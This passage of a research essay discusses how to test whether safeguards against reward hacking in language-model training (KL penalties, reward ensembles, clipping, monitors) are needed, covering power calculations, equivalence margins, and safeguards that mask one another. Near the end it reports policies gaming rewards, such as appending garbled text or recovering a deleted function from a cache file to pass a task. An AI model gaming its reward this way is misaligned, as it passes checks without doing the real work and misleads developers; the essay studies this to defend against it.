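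The scoring program has to stay fixed too. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised one model's measured accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from each response. A safeguard that affected formatting could greatly change the score on such a test without improving any answer.

### How many prompts?

Both arms should answer the same prompts, so that researchers can subtract one score from the other on each prompt. Hard prompts are usually hard for both arms, and the subtraction removes that shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed. If s is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences and δ is the effect to detect, it is

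(1.96 + 0.84)²·s² / δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting an effect of size δ.

With s = 0.5, the formula gives the following numbers for the invented safeguard described above, whose effect is slightly negative at n = 4 and positive later.

| n | Effect | Prompts needed | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.008 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
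| 16 | +0.024 | 3,400 | 54,000 |
| 1,000 | +0.174 | 65 | 65,000 |
| 12,500 | +0.28 | 26 | 325,000 |

A team with 500 prompts would miss the effect at n = 16 about four times in five, but would almost certainly find it at n = 1,000. Testing under weak optimization doesn't save responses either, because it needs so many more prompts that the total is about the same. In practice researchers should use more than 26 prompts at the highest setting, because 26 are too few to represent the range of requests a model receives.

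The table uses the same s at every n, but s probably varies with n. At n = 4, two reward models will often pick the same response, making the difference on that prompt zero. When answers are simply right or wrong, s² is roughly the share of prompts on which one arm is right and the other wrong. The smallest detectable effect therefore depends on the particular comparison as well as the size of the test, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) stresses. With 1,000 prompts, the smallest detectable effect is 2.0 points if the arms disagree on 5% of them and 4.9 points if they disagree on 30%.

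Sampling several answers per prompt also helps when the answers are random. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. This takes a lot of compute for best-of-n sampling, since each extra answer requires n more responses.

### "Not significant" is not "no effect"

Suppose a team tests the invented safeguard at n = 16 with 100 prompts and happens to measure its true effect, +0.024. The standard error is 0.05, so the result is far from significant. But the 90% interval runs from −0.06 to +0.11. If the team had set a margin of 0.1, the data would be compatible with a benefit larger than that or with slight harm.

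To show that an effect is small, one has to test it against the margin. Statisticians use two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above +m and one to rule out effects below −m. Both succeed at the 5% level when the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. A decision to remove a safeguard needs only the upper test, since a harmful safeguard isn't load-bearing either. There are then three possible outcomes at each point of the sweep:

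- If the interval lies entirely above the margin, the safeguard is load-bearing there.
- If it lies entirely below the margin, the safeguard is not load-bearing there.
- If it contains the margin, the test hasn't settled the matter.

With 400 prompts instead of 100, the interval would run from −0.02 to +0.07, and the team could conclude that the safeguard doesn't matter at n = 16. About 270 prompts would give an 80% chance of reaching this conclusion, far fewer than the 3,400 needed to detect the effect.

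Researchers rarely set a margin for equivalence before testing. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance. In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, yet on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other was wrong. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 problems. The correct number is about 3,800, because 2,730 problems give only about 60% power when there is no true difference.

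Choosing the equivalence margin after seeing the results can decide the outcome. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, 5 of 10 pairs of models counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 and all 10 with a margin of 0.03. A team that has no margin can report the tightest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such a margin as ruling out larger effects, not as proof of equivalence, and calls a result inconclusive if the margin is too wide to be useful. It also notes that a margin found at one setting doesn't limit how far small effects can build up over repeated rounds, which is the worry with a safeguard tested under weak optimization.

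A very large test has the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant.

### Report the curve and the onset

The main result should be a graph of the effect at every setting, with intervals, next to the true and proxy rewards of both arms and the true reward of the starting policy. A summary can give the onset and the largest effect in the range.

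The onset needs its own interval, which will often be wide. In the invented example, the onset for a margin of 0.1 is n = 147. With 400 prompts, the 90% interval for the effect extends 0.04 in each direction, and moving the whole curve up or down by that much puts the onset at n = 47 or n = 430. Researchers can estimate the onset's interval by resampling their prompts and training runs many times, recomputing the curve each time, and taking the middle 90% of the onsets. If some resamples never reach the margin, the upper end of the interval lies beyond the tested range.

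Treating the first significant point as the onset would make the onset look too early, because eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm when the safeguard does nothing. Requiring the effect to stay above the margin at the next setting would prevent most of these false alarms.

### Where to save compute

Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with the proxy and gold models. Researchers don't have to generate and score new responses for each smaller n, because Gao and colleagues used an estimator, taken from Nakano and colleagues, that estimates the results for every smaller n from one large sample.

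Take N responses to a prompt and rank them by proxy score, with rank 1 the lowest. If one picks n of them at random, the response with rank i will be the best of the n when the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 responses below it. The probability of this is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each response's gold score by this probability and adding up gives the average result of best-of-n sampling over all possible choices. For example, suppose that four responses, from lowest to highest proxy score, have gold scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. The estimates for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.40, 0.47, 0.38 and 0.20, so these four responses already show true reward rising and falling.

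An ablation of an ensemble or a conservative estimate can use the same responses for both arms, ranking them once by each arm's score. The estimates are less reliable near n = N, where each prompt contributes only one response, so drawing more responses than the largest n of interest helps.

A team could reduce compute further because, by the power calculation, high settings need few prompts and low settings need few responses per prompt. It could draw 12,500 responses for each of 100 prompts and 16 for each of another 3,400. At Coste and colleagues' GPU time per response, that would take about 73 GPU hours instead of 700.

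Reinforcement learning has no such shortcut, because the policy's responses change after every update. A team can evaluate checkpoints from a single run, but it needs a separate run for each value of β and has to repeat each run.

One alternative is to fit a formula to shorter runs and extrapolate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for mathematics problems with checkable answers. They fitted the share of problems solved after C hours of computing to the curve

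R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting value, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the point at which half the gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the rise is. Fits to the first 8,000 GPU hours predicted the next 8,000 closely, and a fit to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run predicted its result at 100,000.

This is impressive, but the curve can't bend downwards while A is above R₀, so it can't predict overoptimization, only how fast a healthy run will improve.

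Gao and colleagues' formulas allow for a decline, and their extrapolation from 1,000 to 60,000 responses per prompt was accurate. Predicting a decline from a small test is much riskier. In the invented example, true reward without the safeguard is d(1 − 0.20·d) and peaks at n ≈ 1,400. Suppose a team fits the two coefficients to results at n = 4 and n = 16, and the second result is too high by 0.025, which is one standard error with 400 prompts. The fitted curve would then peak at n ≈ 13,500. Extrapolation is useful for choosing how much optimization pressure to test next, but only a run at the higher pressure can show that the safeguard isn't needed there.

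### What published ablations do

*AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that plan ablations, describes ablation studies as aiming to attribute a method's performance to its major components. A single number per component suits that aim, but it can't show how a safeguard's effect changes with optimization strength.

Some studies vary the setting but don't systematically vary optimization pressure. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested common reinforcement learning techniques separately on models of two sizes, before and after instruction training, with problems of three difficulty levels. Most techniques were sensitive to the setup. For instance, averaging the loss over individual tokens helped models without instruction training but did little for the others. The same approach would work for safeguards if it also varied training length or β.

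NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* compared two sampling temperatures, which control how random the policy's responses are during training, both early and late in a long training process. In the early comparison, a temperature of 0.6 initially produced higher rewards than 1.2, but training at 0.6 then became unstable and 1.2 overtook it, so a short ablation would have picked the wrong temperature. The higher temperature also did better when the researchers repeated the comparison in the seventh of eight stages, even though a strong policy might be expected to benefit from less randomness by then.

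Repeating an ablation late in training can reveal whether a component's value has changed, and it takes little extra compute because it starts from an existing checkpoint. But it provides only two data points, and NVIDIA's stages differed in several other ways, so it would have been hard to explain any disagreement between the results. Because temperature isn't a safeguard against errors in the proxy, the comparison is more useful as a model for the design than as evidence about reward hacking.

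Khatri and colleagues come closest to a full sweep for reinforcement learning. They removed one part at a time from their final recipe, trained each version for 16,000 GPU hours and compared the fitted curves. The ceiling A varied by about 0.02 by chance across three runs of the complete recipe, which gave them a margin for judging the differences. Some choices that looked better with little compute, such as smaller batches, were worse with more.

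They also found that computing the model's final outputs at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their initial setup but made little difference in the final recipe. They kept it anyway, and it helped again when they trained a larger model of a different design. But their recipe has no KL penalty to remove, and their true reward and proxy reward came from the same kind of check on the final answer, so their sweep couldn't have detected the effect of a safeguard against reward hacking.

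For best-of-n sampling, researchers have already done much of the compute-intensive work. Singh recommends that researchers publish their results for every test item. With the proxy and gold scores of Coste and colleagues' 12.5 million responses, anyone could calculate an ensemble's effect at every n up to 12,500, choose a margin and locate the onset without generating new responses.

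## How many safeguards does a method need if they cover for one another?

A sweep like the one described above removes one safeguard and leaves the others in place. If two safeguards prevent the same failure, removing either one changes little at any pressure, because the other still works. Suppose a method has a KL penalty and a reward ensemble, and reaches these accuracies under strong optimization (the numbers are invented):

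| | With ensemble | Without ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| With KL penalty | 70 | 69 |
| Without KL penalty | 69 | 20 |

Removing either safeguard alone lowers the score by only one point, because the other covers for it. With a margin of five points, neither safeguard appears necessary when tested alone, but if a team therefore removed both, the score would fall by 50 points. The method needs one of the two, though it hardly matters which.

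Adding each safeguard separately to a bare method leads to the opposite mistake. Either one would add 49 points, so the team would conclude that it needs both.

Xu and colleagues' summarization experiment nearly fits this pattern. Removing either the KL penalty or the pessimistic reward model alone from the full method raised the win rate by four to five points, but removing both cut it from 36.0% to 7.2%.

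### Testing combinations

A factorial design trains a version of the method for every combination of parts. With two safeguards, this adds only one arm to an ordinary ablation, the one with neither. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which plans such an experiment for a recommendation system, measures how two parts interact by

M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀,

where M is the score and the two digits show whether each part is present. In the invented example this is 70 − 69 − 69 + 20 = −48. Zero would mean that each part adds the same amount with or without the other. A negative value means that their benefits overlap, and a positive one that they help more together.

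Some overlap is unavoidable when a score has a maximum. If two parts each raise accuracy from 50% to 90% on their own, they can't raise it to 130% together. The score with neither part therefore matters more than the size of the interaction when deciding whether to delete both.

*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) reports tests of every combination of four features in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. One feature raised the quality score by 0.30 when a second feature was off, but by about 0.06 when the second was on. The 95% interval for this interaction almost reached zero, so the evidence that the two features overlap is only suggestive.

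Testing every combination of k safeguards (a full factorial) takes a lot of compute because it has 2^k arms, while removing safeguards one at a time takes k + 1. Five safeguards need 32 arms instead of 6, or 96 runs instead of 18 with three random seeds each. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), one 8,000-step run of a 32-billion-parameter model on coding problems took about 11,300 GPU hours. At that rate, the 96 runs would take about 1.1 million GPU hours.

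A fractional factorial design trains only some of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used one to test four parts with 8 arms instead of 16, covering the version with no parts, the version with all four, and the six with exactly two. This design estimates each part's average effect without mixing in the interactions between pairs. But it can't separate the interaction of parts A and B from that of C and D, so a team that saw signs of masking would need a few more runs to tell which pair was responsible.

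*CONCORD-Rec* proposes saving runs in another way, by testing three parts in all eight combinations and then adding a fourth part only to the best and most informative combinations.

The smallest useful addition is one arm with all the safeguards removed. If that arm fails even though removing any one safeguard did no harm, at least two safeguards are covering for each other. The team can then remove safeguards one after another, leaving each one out for good if its removal did no harm. In the invented example, removing the penalty lowers accuracy to 69, and removing the ensemble as well lowers it to 20, so the ensemble stays.

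Removing parts in sequence takes at most k + 1 arms, but it has two weaknesses. First, small losses can add up. Five removals that each lose four points would all pass a five-point margin but lose 20 points in total. Comparing every version with the full method, instead of with the version before it, prevents this. Second, the order of removal can affect the result. If one safeguard does the same job as two others combined, removing it first leaves two necessary parts, while removing the other two first leaves one.

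### The KL penalty and the ensemble together

In their PPO runs with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues trained policies on single reward models and on conservative ensembles, with KL penalties of several weights. These runs can serve as a factorial experiment, though they weren't designed as one.

| | No KL penalty | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Overoptimization | Overoptimization | No overoptimization, but a marked loss of performance |
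| Conservative ensemble | Less overoptimization | No overoptimization and no notable loss | Final true reward at least as high as with a single model |

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 could prevent overoptimization alone. With the ensemble, a weight of 0.01, one twentieth as large, was enough. At that lower weight, removing either the ensemble or the penalty brought overoptimization back.

A team that used the strong penalty would therefore have had reason to remove the ensemble. If the team later weakened the penalty to recover the lost performance, overoptimization would return, and the team could not have predicted this from the earlier ablation.

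The method with fewer parts also performed worse here, because a penalty strong enough to work alone held back learning. A count of parts doesn't show how strong each one has to be. Outside their main comparison, Coste and colleagues ran PPO with only one seed per setting, though they saw little variation between seeds. All of these results come from one policy size and fairly short training, so the factor of twenty may not apply to other methods.

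Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of reward hacking. They argue that a robust method should combine limits on drift with changes to the reward, because reducing optimization pressure doesn't repair an unreliable reward and reshaping a reward doesn't make it withstand excessive pressure. This is a judgement about the literature, and few experiments have tested the combinations directly.

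### Safeguards that nobody lists

Most training runs also contain limits that never appear in an ablation table. Coste and colleagues' PPO runs had at least four: PPO clipped each update at 20%, the learning rate started at one millionth and fell to a tenth of that, answers could not exceed 256 tokens, and most runs ended after 3,000 steps. The length limit alone would stop a policy from exploiting a reward model that overrates very long answers. Keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one is another safeguard.

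PPO's limit on each update may be especially important. Gao and colleagues note that the slower drift it causes seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, though they didn't know why. Their finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping therefore comes from adding a second limit on drift to a method that already had one.

The choice of training problems can act as a safeguard too. *ThinkPrior* (2026) compared two methods of choosing problems, each with and without a KL penalty, over 300 steps. With the first method, accuracy fell by more than ten points from its peak in four of six runs without the penalty and two of four with it. With the second, it never fell that far in ten runs. Those ten runs can't show whether the penalty helps, because there was no such drop to prevent even without it. The samples are small, and the researchers chose this definition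 of failure after seeing the results. Under their original definition, the first method failed in two of six runs without the penalty and the second in none of six, a difference that could easily be chance.

A stricter definition of the reward can have the same effect. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Ant Group's language models to reason about mathematics. When the format rule required only tags around the reasoning, the policy appended endless garbled text to its answers. Also requiring the response to end after the answer prevented this.

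Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, gives a production example in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor kept a KL penalty and never trained on the same prompt twice. It left out a technique that ignores responses cut off at the length limit, because the technique showed no benefit at small scale. But Composer 2 summarizes its own work when it runs out of space, so few responses reach the limit. The technique might have no value, or the summaries might make it unnecessary by preventing most cutoffs. Removing the summaries would be one way to find out, though they are useful for other reasons.

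Researchers can't test every setting this way, but they can at least list the ones that limit how far or how fast the policy moves, and loosen several of them together in one extra arm. If the method still doesn't fail without the named safeguard in that arm, the null result is much stronger.

### The number of necessary parts changes with the conditions

We can define the number of parts a method needs as the size of the smallest set of parts that keeps its true reward within the margin of the full version's. In the first example this number is one, which avoids the undercount. Like the ablation effect, it applies only at a stated optimization pressure and on stated inputs.

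Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show how quickly the number of safeguards a method needs can change. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. In the simplest setup, the model generated a batch of responses and was then updated once. The only safeguard that proved necessary there was a correction for small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model, and training collapsed without it.

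To learn faster, developers often split a large batch into several portions and update the model after each, so later updates use responses from an outdated policy. Zheng and colleagues found two more safeguards essential in this setup, clipping and routing replay. Routing replay applies to models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and it makes training use the same parameters that were active during generation. When the researchers split the batch into two or four portions, removing either safeguard made training collapse early. In the simplest setup, with only one update per batch, routing replay had brought no improvement and clipping has no role.

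The best version of routing replay also depended on the number of portions. One version worked better with two, and another with four or eight. An earlier study had found that the second version helped even with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from that study's short runs, of at most 180 steps, and partly from its more precise arithmetic.

Run length had a similar effect in Tang and colleagues' experiments. With no correction for numerical differences, a 104-billion-parameter model collapsed within about 800 steps. A partial correction delayed the collapse until about step 2,700, and a full correction prevented it. In an ablation stopped at 500 steps, correction would have seemed unnecessary, and at 2,000 steps the partial correction would have seemed sufficient.

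Tang and colleagues also found that first-stage training collapsed without the KL penalty, even though its weight was only 0.0001. They dropped the penalty in the second stage because that stage started from a much stronger model. Later in training, they replaced the rule that checked answers with an AI judge, a change that can make a KL penalty much more important. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, still rose from 88.1% to 92.5% in the second stage. They don't report a second-stage run with the penalty, so its effect there is unknown.

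These failures came from unstable training more than from reward hacking, but safeguards against reward hacking can follow the same pattern. That makes it hard to say which of two methods is simpler. Suppose method A trains on an AI judge's grades. It always needs clipping, and on familiar prompts it also needs a KL penalty from step 300, a second judge from step 2,000 and human audits from step 5,000. On unfamiliar prompts, it needs those three from steps 30, 200 and 500. Method B runs tests on computer code and always needs hidden tests, an isolated environment and clipping.

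| Training steps | Method A, familiar prompts | Method A, unfamiliar prompts | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In this invented example, A needs fewer parts than B in a short test but more in a long run. On unfamiliar prompts, A already needs more by step 1,000. A paper that compared the two methods after 100 steps could correctly report that A needs fewer parts, but a developer who relied on that result for a long run would choose the more complicated method.

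### What an idle part costs

Developers have good reasons to delete parts that show no benefit. KL penalties and ensembles both take extra compute, and each part adds settings to tune. Five parts with three candidate values each give 243 combinations, and developers who can't search them properly may end up with a worse method than a well-tuned simple one.

Parts of a method can do harm directly, as the KL penalty did for the smaller policy when a rule graded its mathematics. Outside language models, *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (2026) tested four optional parts of a search algorithm in all 16 combinations, over 13,920 runs, and found that one part made results worse. Removing the optional parts improved the algorithm's average rank on a set of test functions from 3.90 to 3.41, where lower is better.

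Tang and colleagues made it a principle to add a part only if training strictly required it. They could apply this principle with some confidence because their ablations ran for thousands of steps. If they had judged the parts after 100 steps, they would have removed some that their longer runs depended on.

The argument for keeping an idle part is that it works like insurance. Let p be the chance that real use takes the method past the part's onset, L the loss there without the part, and c the everyday cost of having it below the onset. The part is worth keeping if

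p·L > (1 − p)·c,

that is, if p is greater than c/(c + L).

The mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues let us estimate how high p, the chance that developers will replace the rule with an AI judge, must be to justify the penalty. For the larger policy, the penalty lowered performance by 0.5 points under the rule and raised it by 53.6 under the judge, so keeping it makes sense if p is above 0.9%. Even if the true loss under the rule were three points, the threshold would be only about 5%. For the smaller policy, the penalty lowered performance by 7.9 points under the rule and raised it by 3.5 under the judge, so the threshold is 69%, which is too high for most developers to keep it.

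The same calculation works in GPU hours. Suppose a safeguard adds 5% to an 11,300-hour run, or about 560 hours, and a collapse halfway through would waste about 5,600 hours. The safeguard is worth adding if it prevents a collapse in at least one run in ten. If developers can restart from a recent checkpoint, they lose less, so the threshold is higher. If nobody notices the failure before release, the loss could be far greater than the wasted compute.

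Masking complicates the rule because a safeguard's L depends on which other safeguards are present. In the first example, L for either safeguard is one point if the other is present and 49 points if it is not. A team that calculated both values from the full method might delete both safeguards. It should decide whether to keep one, then recalculate L for the other.

A second safeguard is also useful as a backup. Suppose the KL penalty in that example fails in 5% of runs, perhaps because of a programming error like the one that makes some KL terms penalize nothing. Under strong optimization, the ensemble then adds one point in 95% of runs and 49 points in the other 5%, or 3.4 points on average. The backup is less useful if the same error would disable both safeguards.

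Developers can also use a safeguard only in the runs that need it. *Frontier Learning* (2026) used a small KL penalty and looser clipping in its 500-step runs, but not in shorter ones, to stop the policy's responses from becoming too uniform. This avoids the safeguards' drawbacks when they aren't needed, but it works only if developers have a fair idea of when the failure begins.

### Which pressures should count?

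One objection to the insurance argument is that people can use it to defend any part of a method. If a safeguard shows no benefit after 1,000 steps, its supporters can say it will matter after 10,000, and if it still shows none, after 100,000. No experiment could then justify removing a part, and methods would only grow more complicated.

Developers can avoid this by fixing the range of pressures and inputs before the test, based on how they expect to use the method. A part that doesn't matter anywhere in that range, either alone or as cover for another part, should be removed. Anyone who wants to keep it has to show that the range was too narrow, for example by pointing to a planned run that exceeds it. Fixing the range also makes p less arbitrary, because developers can estimate p from their plans.

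Recent training runs vary too much in length for any single range to suit them all. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a released model whose final reinforcement learning run lasted only 40 steps. That run took 763 GPU hours, compared with about 25,000 for the main phase of continued pretraining. A developer who plans a similarly short run doesn't need a safeguard that only starts to matter at 2,000 steps.

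Other runs are a hundred times as long. Tang and colleagues trained their 104-billion-parameter model for 5,200 steps and a trillion-parameter model for 3,600 steps in just the first of three reinforcement learning stages. The 32-billion-parameter models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* trained for 4,000 to 8,000 steps. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), much smaller models trained for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and accuracy kept improving with more training. For the smallest model, reinforcement learning's share of compute in the best-performing setups rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew.

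Research experiments are often much shorter. *PriFT* (2026) stopped its reinforcement learning runs after 100 steps because of a limited budget. That was enough for its purpose of comparing starting points for training, but an ablation that short would provide little evidence about safeguards in a run of several thousand steps.

Step counts are only a rough guide, because a step can involve a few hundred responses or many thousands, and one or several updates. A team should therefore set its range in the units of its own method. If it plans 4,000 steps and expects to reuse the recipe for a run four times as long, the range should extend to 16,000. If it can't test that far, it should record the safeguard's value at the upper end as unknown.

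Plans can also change quickly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that, within a few months of releasing Composer 1, the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, using more compute than its pretraining had. Any range based on Composer 1 would have been out of date.

*Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and that the policy found increasingly sophisticated ways around them. In one task, the policy had to rebuild a deleted function. It worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered part of the function's definition. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor detected these exploits with monitoring tools based on AI agents. An ablation of those tools on an earlier, weaker policy might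 have shown no benefit because that policy had no such exploits to detect.

Developers who remove a safeguard should therefore record the range in which they tested its removal, and repeat the test before a run that goes beyond that range.
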